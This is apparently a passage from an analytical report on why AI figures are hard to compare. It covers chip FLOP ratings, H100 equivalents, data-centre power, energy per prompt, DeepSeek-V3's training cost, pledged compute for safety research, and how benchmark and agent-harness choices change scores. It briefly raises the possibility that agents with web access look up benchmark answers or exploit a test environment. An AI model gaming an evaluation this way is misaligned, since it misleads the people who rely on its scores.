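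The differences carry over to whole clusters. In its 2022 announcement, NVIDIA rated 256 connected H100s at "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute", where FP8 is the 8-bit format and an exaFLOP here means 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. That matches the preliminary rating of 4,000 TFLOP/s per chip. The same 256 chips provide about half an exaFLOP per second in dense 8-bit, a quarter in dense 16-bit and less than a fiftieth in 64-bit, the format that much scientific computing needs. NVIDIA's wording is precise, but anyone who shortens it to "one exaFLOP" and compares it with a dense 16-bit cluster's rating will overstate the H100 cluster's relative performance by a factor of four.

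### H100 equivalents

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts often convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. The result depends on which speeds the analyst compares. In its announcement, NVIDIA rates the H100 at 3.2 times the speed of its predecessor, the A100, when both use 16-bit numbers. The ratio is 6.4 if the H100 uses 8-bit numbers, a format the A100 lacks. A cluster of 16,000 A100s is therefore worth 5,000 H100 equivalents by the first ratio and 2,500 by the second. NVIDIA also advertises "up to 30x" faster inference (running a finished model), which would reduce the figure to about 530.

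H100s come in different versions, so one H100 does not always count as one H100 equivalent. The PCIe version, which fits standard servers, has 76% of the SXM version's 16-bit speed and 60% of its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text, so 60% may be the better conversion rate for a company that mostly serves users.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million, with an interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million. The second interval contains the first, so the estimates are too uncertain to show which company had more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figures cover the compute each developer uses, including capacity rented from cloud companies, rather than what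 it owns. They also combine compute for research with compute for serving customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, so its research total would be closer to 0.9 million.

### What a megawatt covers

Outsiders often have to infer the number of chips from power figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, for example, converts the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Such a conversion requires knowing what the power figure includes.

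The narrowest boundary for measuring power covers only the AI chips. A wider one covers all the IT equipment, including ordinary processors, memory, storage and networking. The widest covers the whole facility, including cooling and losses in power conversion. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). A PUE of 1.2 means the rest of the facility adds 20% to the IT power.

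The table covers a hypothetical site with 70,000 H100s. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, and the rest of the IT equipment is assumed to draw another 500 watts per chip. The PUE of 1.09 is Google's average for its own data centres.

| Boundary | Watts per H100 | Power of the site |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | 700 | 49 MW |
| All IT equipment | 1,200 | 84 MW |
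| Whole facility, PUE 1.09 | 1,308 | 92 MW |
| Whole facility, PUE 1.2 | 1,440 | 101 MW |

A reader who mistook the 101 MW for chip power would infer 144,000 H100s, about twice the real number. These power figures are also maximum ratings. A site usually draws less, so its annual electricity use will be lower than its capacity multiplied by the hours in a year.

Companies also report capacity at different stages. Installed capacity is equipment in place, contracted capacity is what suppliers have agreed to deliver, and planned capacity may be no more than an announcement. If the owner of this site has a second site of the same size under contract and plans eight more, it could truthfully report its capacity as 101 MW installed, 202 MW including contracts or 1 GW including plans. The range from chips in use to planned facilities is about twentyfold.

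### Energy per prompt

Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. They measured power at the machines serving the app over a day or longer, then divided the energy by the number of prompts. The active AI chips account for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, idle machines held ready for surges in traffic for 0.02, and cooling and other overhead for 0.02. The total leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the internet connection between those devices and Google.

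The paper also gives a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, designed to resemble those in earlier benchmark studies. It counts only the active chips, and only in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Readers can use the paper's breakdown to separate the effects of these two restrictions.

| What counts (Wh per prompt) | All data centres | Most efficient 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips only | 0.14 | 0.10 |
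| Chips, other processors and memory, idle machines, overhead | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The 2.4-fold gap between Google's two figures is only partly due to the difference in boundary. Narrowing the boundary lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14, and choosing the best data centres lowers it further to 0.10.

Google also uses "median" in an unusual way. It calculates the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranks the models by that average, and publishes the average for the model that serves the prompt in the middle of the ranking. Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each, a medium one 30% at 0.5 Wh and a large one 10% at 3 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 0.57 Wh. A billion prompts would use 570 megawatt-hours, while multiplying the median by a billion would give only 200. The median would stay the same if the large model's consumption doubled, but would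 jump to 0.5 Wh if the small model's share fell below half.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with very high consumption distort the mean, and those outliers vary a lot over time. The median is a good choice for describing a typical prompt, but it is unsuitable for estimating Google's total consumption. Using the median also affects trends. The paper reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold over a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Google attributes the fall partly to smaller models, so some of it may come from a different model now serving the median prompt.

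Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, which is close to Google's median of 0.24 Wh. He gave no boundary or method, and Elsworth and colleagues consider the number impossible to compare with others for that reason. If it covers only active chips, applying Google's ratio of 1.72 would raise it to 0.58 Wh for the full system. If "average" means the mean, a comparable figure for Google would probably be above 0.24 Wh, because energy-intensive prompts pull a mean upwards. The two published figures are therefore not enough to determine which assistant uses less energy.

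Mistral, a French developer, published a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environmental agency. According to Elsworth and colleagues' summary, a 400-token response has a marginal impact of 1.14 grams of CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. "Marginal" suggests that these figures also exclude training, because one more response does not add to training's impact. Google reports 0.03 grams and 0.26 millilitres for its median prompt, which is not tied to a particular response length.

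Some of the carbon gap comes from accounting. Google uses market-based emissions, which give it credit for the clean energy it buys, at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average for the grids that supply its data centres was 345 grams. With the grid figure, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times the published value but still far below Mistral's. Google's water figure covers water that evaporates at the data centres and omits what power stations use. Differences in models, response lengths and hardware presumably explain part of the remaining gap, but nobody can tell from the published totals how much each contributes.

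Researchers have proposed two main ways to standardise such measurements. AI Energy Score, a public ranking, runs every model on the same type of chip and handles one request at a time. ML.ENERGY, a research benchmark, groups requests into batches as a commercial service would, which uses the chips more efficiently. Elsworth and colleagues found that two existing measurement approaches gave about 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, a sixfold difference. To account for the rest of the system, AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for other processors and memory and applying a PUE of 1.2, which together multiply chip energy by 1.56, while *MIT Technology Review* doubled the ML.ENERGY results.

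Google proposes its full boundary as a standard for companies that run large services. Tests on identical hardware are better for comparing models, while measurements in production are better for comparing the services people use, so a single number cannot serve both purposes. Google's boundary seems sound, since counting only the active chips would miss about 40% of the energy in its full figure. A standard would be more useful if it also required companies to report the mean, which Google could calculate from the same data.

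### The cost of training DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose reported training cost of about 5.6 million dollars became famous. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how the company calculated this figure. The initial training took 2.664 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 hours, and the training that followed took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour to get 5.576 million dollars.

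The figure is therefore an estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final run. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the cluster. Buying the 2,048 H800s would cost about 61 million dollars at an assumed 30,000 dollars per chip, though the owner could also use them for other models.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates from the model's design that training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's count, which suggests that the count is plausible. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's, almost entirely because it assumes a lower price, equivalent to $1.16 per chip-hour. Chip-hours are therefore a better basis for comparison than dollars, provided the chips are similar.

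Commentators compared the 5.6 million dollars for DeepSeek-V3 with very different sums. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with estimates of 50 to 100 million dollars for GPT-4, which makes DeepSeek-V3 9 to 18 times cheaper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that the model cost one fiftieth as much as comparable models, which implies that each of them cost about 280 million dollars. A fair comparison would use the rental cost of the final run for both models. If a rival's figure includes experiments or hardware purchases, some of the apparent saving comes from counting different costs. These ratios are therefore poor evidence of how much DeepSeek saved, though it may well have trained its model unusually cheaply.

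The boundary can change even within a single table. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists training hours and costs for many models, but three of its entries cover quite different amounts of work. The following table compares these three, applying DeepSeek's 2-dollar price to each.

| Model | What the hours cover | Chip-hours | Cost at 2 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
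| DeepSeek-V3 | The whole final run | 2,788,000 | 5.6 million dollars |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning only | 258,048 | 0.52 million dollars |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B-IT | Further training of an existing Llama model | 76,160 | 0.15 million dollars |

MiniMax-M1 appears to cost a tenth as much as DeepSeek-V3, but its hours omit the further training on 7.5 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. The Llama-SEA-LION entry omits Meta's original training of Llama, which probably took most of the computation behind the model. The figures in the last column therefore cover different work for each of the three models, so a government could not use them as budgets for the same project.

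### Shares of compute for safety research

Companies also publish compute figures as percentages, and readers need to know what total these refer to. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The subheading promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body of the post, OpenAI said it would dedicate the 20% over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and that it expected many teams to contribute.

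This wording is ambiguous in at least three ways. "Secured" could mean only installed chips or also those under contract. The pledge could be for a fifth of that capacity throughout the four years, or for a smaller share each year that adds up to a fifth. The compute could be for the new team or for anyone at OpenAI who worked on the problem. Only the July 2023 cut-off was fairly clear, and press accounts often omitted it. Tech Brew, for instance, later described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

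The team had disbanded by May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One of the people said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the share. It could have been 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

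That August, Altman described the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024). The article's own text changed this minimum to a maximum, "up to 20%". OpenAI also told US senators that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company. The body of the 2023 post partly supports this because it mentions many teams, but the post's stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety in general. It also described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts on the safety of current models.

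Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* returned to the dispute in 2026. In passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of that compute was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

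The 1% to 2% and the 20% have different denominators, because OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025. A fifth of the capacity at the end of 2023 would be only 1.2% of the capacity two years later, so OpenAI could eventually have kept the promise in full with a very small share of its total. But this growth does not explain the shortfall while the team existed. If capacity grew steadily at fourfold per year, 20% of the end-2023 capacity would still have been about 12% of the total in May 2024, and 5% of the end-2023 capacity would have been about 3%. The reported share is below both, and is consistent with the pledge only if most of the compute was to come at the end. The case that OpenAI gave the team less compute than it promised is therefore strong. Checking whether it met the company-wide version of the pledge would require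 the 2023 total and a count of the compute used for all safety work.

Anthropic has since published a share with a clearer denominator, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). In one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research done by AI itself, the share was 12%. These shares are conservative because Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. If, for example, 6% of compute went to safety alone and another 10% served both purposes equally, a company that counted the shared work as safety work would report 16%.

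Some retellings omit that the percentages are shares of research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the result as 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" for "safety monitoring". This presents the percentages as shares of all compute and treats 12%, the figure for a subset, as the top of a range. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. Any safety work outside research would add to that.

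According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some of the research depends more on people than on chips. A developer could raise its safety share by choosing methods that need more computation, without learning more about safety. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one large training run can increase the denominator. If Anthropic published its share regularly under fixed rules, readers could at least see whether it is rising or falling. Comparing that share with OpenAI's 20% would require OpenAI to publish a research total and a safety total for the same kind of period.

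## Question-and-answer benchmarks: prompts, sampling and scoring

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest AI benchmarks to run. It has 198 questions on graduate-level science, each with four possible answers. An evaluator sends each question to a model, finds the letter of the model's answer in the reply and checks it against the key. Two evaluators can still get different scores from the same model, because each step involves choices.

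### From question to mark

The evaluator first has to choose the questions. According to the blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?*, GPQA has an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and a Diamond set of 198, which is the hardest. A score labelled only "GPQA" could come from any of the three.

Prompts can differ between testing programs, and between models tested with the same program. Of the four public programs that Epoch AI compared, two ask the model to think step by step and two do not. OpenAI's simple-evals, one of the four, also changes its system prompt from model to model. Several OpenAI models get the single sentence "You are a helpful assistant", Claude 3 Opus gets a long set of instructions, and reasoning models get no system prompt.

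The temperature setting can also change a score, even when the model stays the same. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable next token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from one third to 100%. At temperature 1 its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets a question right only if its chance at temperature 1 was above one half. This is true of three quarters of the questions, so its score rises to 75%.

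The program then has to find the answer in the reply, usually by searching for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: C". In Epoch AI's own tests, a reply in any other form gets no points. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, although random guessing would score 25%. Even if the model knew no science and only guessed, the program must have been unable to read about 40% of its replies.

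The scoring method can matter more than the prompt. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, than in Meta's own paper. To find out why, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU. The original program, from the benchmark's creators, took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, even if another output was more probable. HELM, from Stanford, had the model write its answer and marked anything but the right letter as wrong. EleutherAI's program, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text.

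| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scores seven or eight points higher than Falcon-40B under the first two methods and four points lower under the third. The third method lowered both models' scores but raised GPT-NeoX-20B's, so no fixed correction would convert one kind of score into another. EleutherAI has since changed its program to match the original. But Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra.

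### The company that runs the model

An evaluator without enough chips to run an open model has to choose one of the many companies that host such models. To measure the effect of this choice, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs for each. Every model's scores varied by host, and the differences were especially large for GLM-4.6. It scored around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

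Epoch AI traced the differences to faults in how the requests were handled. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived, and some returned empty or truncated replies. Others allowed shorter replies than they advertised. A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Failed requests counted as wrong answers, so a model that would otherwise get 80% of questions right will score 40% on a host where half the requests fail. The low scores are useful to a customer choosing a host, but they are poor evidence of how well GLM-4.6 can answer the questions.

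Hosting providers ran GLM-4.6, a new model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Independent scores for open models are therefore least reliable just after release, when most people want them. The software interface also affects scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations.

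Closed models have the same problem on a smaller scale. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025 on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult and mostly unpublished math problems, 8 of the 48 requests hit connection errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that such errors generally counted as wrong answers. The published score was 2%, or one problem. If the model had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Its record on the other 40 suggests that the errors lowered its score only a little, but they could have lowered a stronger model's score by many points.

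### Sampling error

With 198 questions and a score of 77%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.2 points, and the difference has to exceed 8.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 6-point range in Epoch AI's experiment with prompts and temperatures, from 74% to 80%, is therefore within the noise.

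This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Miller divides the variance in a score into a part due to which questions are in the test and a part due to how the model happens to answer them. In his example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the second part is two thirds of the total. Two runs of one model on the same questions differ only through that second part. If the same share applies here, the threshold for single runs falls from 8.3 points to about 6.8, which is still more than the 6-point gap. That gap is also between the highest and lowest of several settings, so it will tend to be larger than a gap between two settings chosen in advance. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same program. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that these prompts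 and temperatures affect scores on GPQA Diamond, though it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

Repeating the test reduces only the random variation in the answers. On the same assumption, the 16 runs that Epoch AI gives most models on GPQA Diamond would reduce the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.8, and more runs could not reduce it below 1.7. An evaluator who treated the 3,168 answers as answers to 3,168 separate questions would report a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too small.

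The simple formula for the standard error also gives too low a figure when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. For one Anthropic model, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after allowing for this, about three times the 0.44 from the simple formula.

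A reader who has both models' answers to each question can compare the models more precisely. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so subtracting their results question by question cancels some of the noise. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.2 points to 3.0. A 6-point gap is then just large enough to be significant, which it would not be from the totals alone. Readers cannot make this comparison when developers publish only totals.

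Even with such a comparison, Miller calculates that two models must differ by 13.2 points for a test of 198 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or by 7.5 points with ten answers per question. (He appears to have made a slip in the variance of the difference, as his own formula and assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8.) The standard error shrinks near the top of the scale, to 1.8 points at a score of 93%, but so does the room for models to differ. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", so most gaps between today's leading models are probably too small for it to detect.

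### Several attempts at each question

A model's pass@4 on a benchmark can't be calculated from its average single-attempt score alone, because it also depends on how the model's success rate varies across problems. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, its average score is 50% and its pass@4 is 94%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half also scores 50%, but its pass@4 is 50%.

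Real models fall in between. Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers for *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The last column of the table gives the expected results if every problem had the same 29% chance of being solved in a given run.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Equal chance for every problem |
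|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 32 | 46% | almost 100% |

Some problems were simply out of GPT-5's reach. Epoch AI picked ten that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it solved none of them. A developer who publishes only pass@4 therefore leaves readers unable to work out the single-attempt score. (Independent testers make mistakes too. Epoch AI had meant to use GPT-5's high reasoning setting, but a bug in its software left the model on medium.)

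Pass@k means very little on multiple-choice tests, because someone who guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries. FrontierMath avoids this problem because its answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions, which are hard to guess.

Majority voting also uses several attempts, but only the most common answer is scored. Choosing that answer doesn't require knowing which one is right, so a customer could use voting on a real problem. Pass@k is useful to a customer only if they can recognise the right answer among the attempts, for example by running a test suite on a program.

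Voting also raises some scores and lowers others. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model votes five times. A 50% chance of being right stays at 50%, a 70% chance rises to 84% and a 30% chance falls to 16%. With four options, the result also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model picks the right answer 40% of the time, which gives it a single-attempt score of 40%. If it picks each wrong answer 20% of the time, the right answer will almost always win the vote, given enough votes. If it instead picks one wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer will almost always win.

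### When the questions change

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) had listed a Tier 4 score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5, which matches 17 of the 48 private problems in the old set. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

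The corrections could have raised GPT-5.5's score to 71% at most. The new set has 41 private problems. If the model had failed all seven of the removed problems, its 17 earlier successes would now give it a score of 41%. If it had also failed all 12 of the corrected problems and now solved every one, it would have 29 successes, or 71%. The remaining four points or so of the rise must come from something else, such as a different harness, a different reasoning setting or chance. Chance alone could explain them, since the standard error on 41 problems is about 7 points.

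GPT-5 Pro's score rose 7 points with the change, from 13% on the old set to the 20% Epoch AI now lists, while GPT-5.5's rose about 40, so no single factor converts old scores into new ones. Model rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI as relayed in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) by the consultancy Digital Applied. The old scores may still be usable for ranking, but a trend line that combined the two versions would show a jump in ability that did not happen.

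Smaller fixes can also change scores noticeably when a test has so few problems. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem, and five entries for OpenAI models each gained about two points.

Evaluators may also use different parts of the same benchmark. OpenAI's early FrontierMath scores may have come from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI says this may be one reason their results differed, along with a stronger harness and more computation. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions, so its models might do better on those. In two runs described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen and three of the other 28. These results show no sign of an advantage, but the numbers are very small.

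Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. About 14% of the questions include an image, and some developers report scores on the text-only questions alone. A model that scores 30% on those could score anywhere from 26% on the full exam, if it gets every image question wrong, to 40%, if it gets them all right.

The other choice is whether the model may use tools such as web search. With these tools, the exam tests what a model can find as well as what it knows and can work out. Since most of the questions are public, a model with web access might find the answers. Search can also help in legitimate ways. In Epoch AI's collection of FrontierMath runs, ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search, and it solved 14 problems that no other system did. Its average score on a single run was 27%, slightly below GPT-5's 29%, so systems with similar scores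 can have quite different abilities.

### Developers' scores against independent runs

On GPQA Diamond, at least, developers' scores are mostly not well above those of independent testers, despite the many ways to get a different number. Epoch AI compared the published score with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The last column of the table gives the gap that Epoch AI's test would have counted as significant.

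| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Gap (points) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

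None of the gaps is close to statistically significant. This is good evidence that these models' scores are not inflated by ten points or so, but the test could not reliably detect much smaller inflation. For example, publishing the best of five runs might add two points to a developer's score, which the test would almost certainly have missed.

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the seven developers that did publish a score reported a higher one than Epoch AI measured, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. A rough calculation puts the standard error of that average at about one point, so the pattern could be due to chance or to a small upward bias of up to about three points.

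Epoch AI's standard errors also include variation from the choice of test questions, even though Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198. Comparing the answers question by question would have detected smaller differences. The check covers only one model per developer and one benchmark, so it cannot establish that developers' scores are reliable in general.

An earlier model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, is a clear exception. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI believes the two evaluations used different settings but could not determine which ones mattered, because evaluators often do not report their prompts and temperatures.

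Scores can be reproduced fairly well when the settings are known. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a project in which researchers re-ran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard. Most of their results agreed with the official ones, and they could trace the differences to specific faults in procedure.

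## Agent tests: harness, budget and the treatment of cheating

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, rather than replying once as in a question-and-answer test. The harness sends the model the task, the model replies with an action such as opening a file or running a command, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the model submits its work or the budget runs out. At each step the model has only the tools the harness offers and whatever part of the earlier work the harness sends back. The score therefore depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model.

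### What the harness and the machine contribute

An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. A model that can run code can write a program to search thousands of moves in a puzzle, while a model without that tool has to work through them in text. An agent with web access can also find the benchmark's answers, so evaluators have to maintain a list of blocked sites, as Epoch AI notes.

The harness also manages the context, which is the text the model can read at a given step. Its size is limited, and the record of a long task outgrows it. Some harnesses then delete the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation. Others replace them with a summary, a method called compaction. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, when the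 harness uses compaction. OpenAI adds that a harness that saves its state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. (These retries differ from pass@k, because the agent still submits only one result.)

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. If a coding agent has too little memory to compile a large program, the test may record a failure even though the code is right. A time limit makes the score depend on how fast the host runs the model. With an hour per task, a model that generates 50 tokens per second can write up to 180,000 tokens, and on a host three times as fast it can write up to 540,000. A token limit would allow the same amount of output on both hosts. Epoch AI considers the effect of the test environment moderate compared with that of the harness, unless the environment is broken or the agent can exploit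 it.

The harness strongly affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that involve fixing real software. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. The standard error of the difference between two scores on 500 tasks is about 3 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI also finds that the harness matters most for weaker models, so scores from one harness can't be converted to another by adding a fixed number of points.

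### The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the model's launch day in September 2026. ARC Prize's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score and cost for each level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

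| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) | Cost with Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost with Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
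| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward, but it has to select what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between developers.

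The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the gap between harnesses ranges from about 36 points at max effort to about 80 at low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance. Chance may explain why Astra scored lower in the Standard harness with low effort than with none.

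OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows how a harness can have such an effect, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

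Readers soon mixed up scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on that harness is still very large, but it is about 55 points instead of 92.

ARC Prize has a good reason to prefer a generic harness. In an earlier test with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-written harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A score from such a harness mostly reflects the work of the people who wrote it. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its features are general and any customer can use them. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models to build on their earlier reasoning,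 so a test without that reasoning does not reflect real use.

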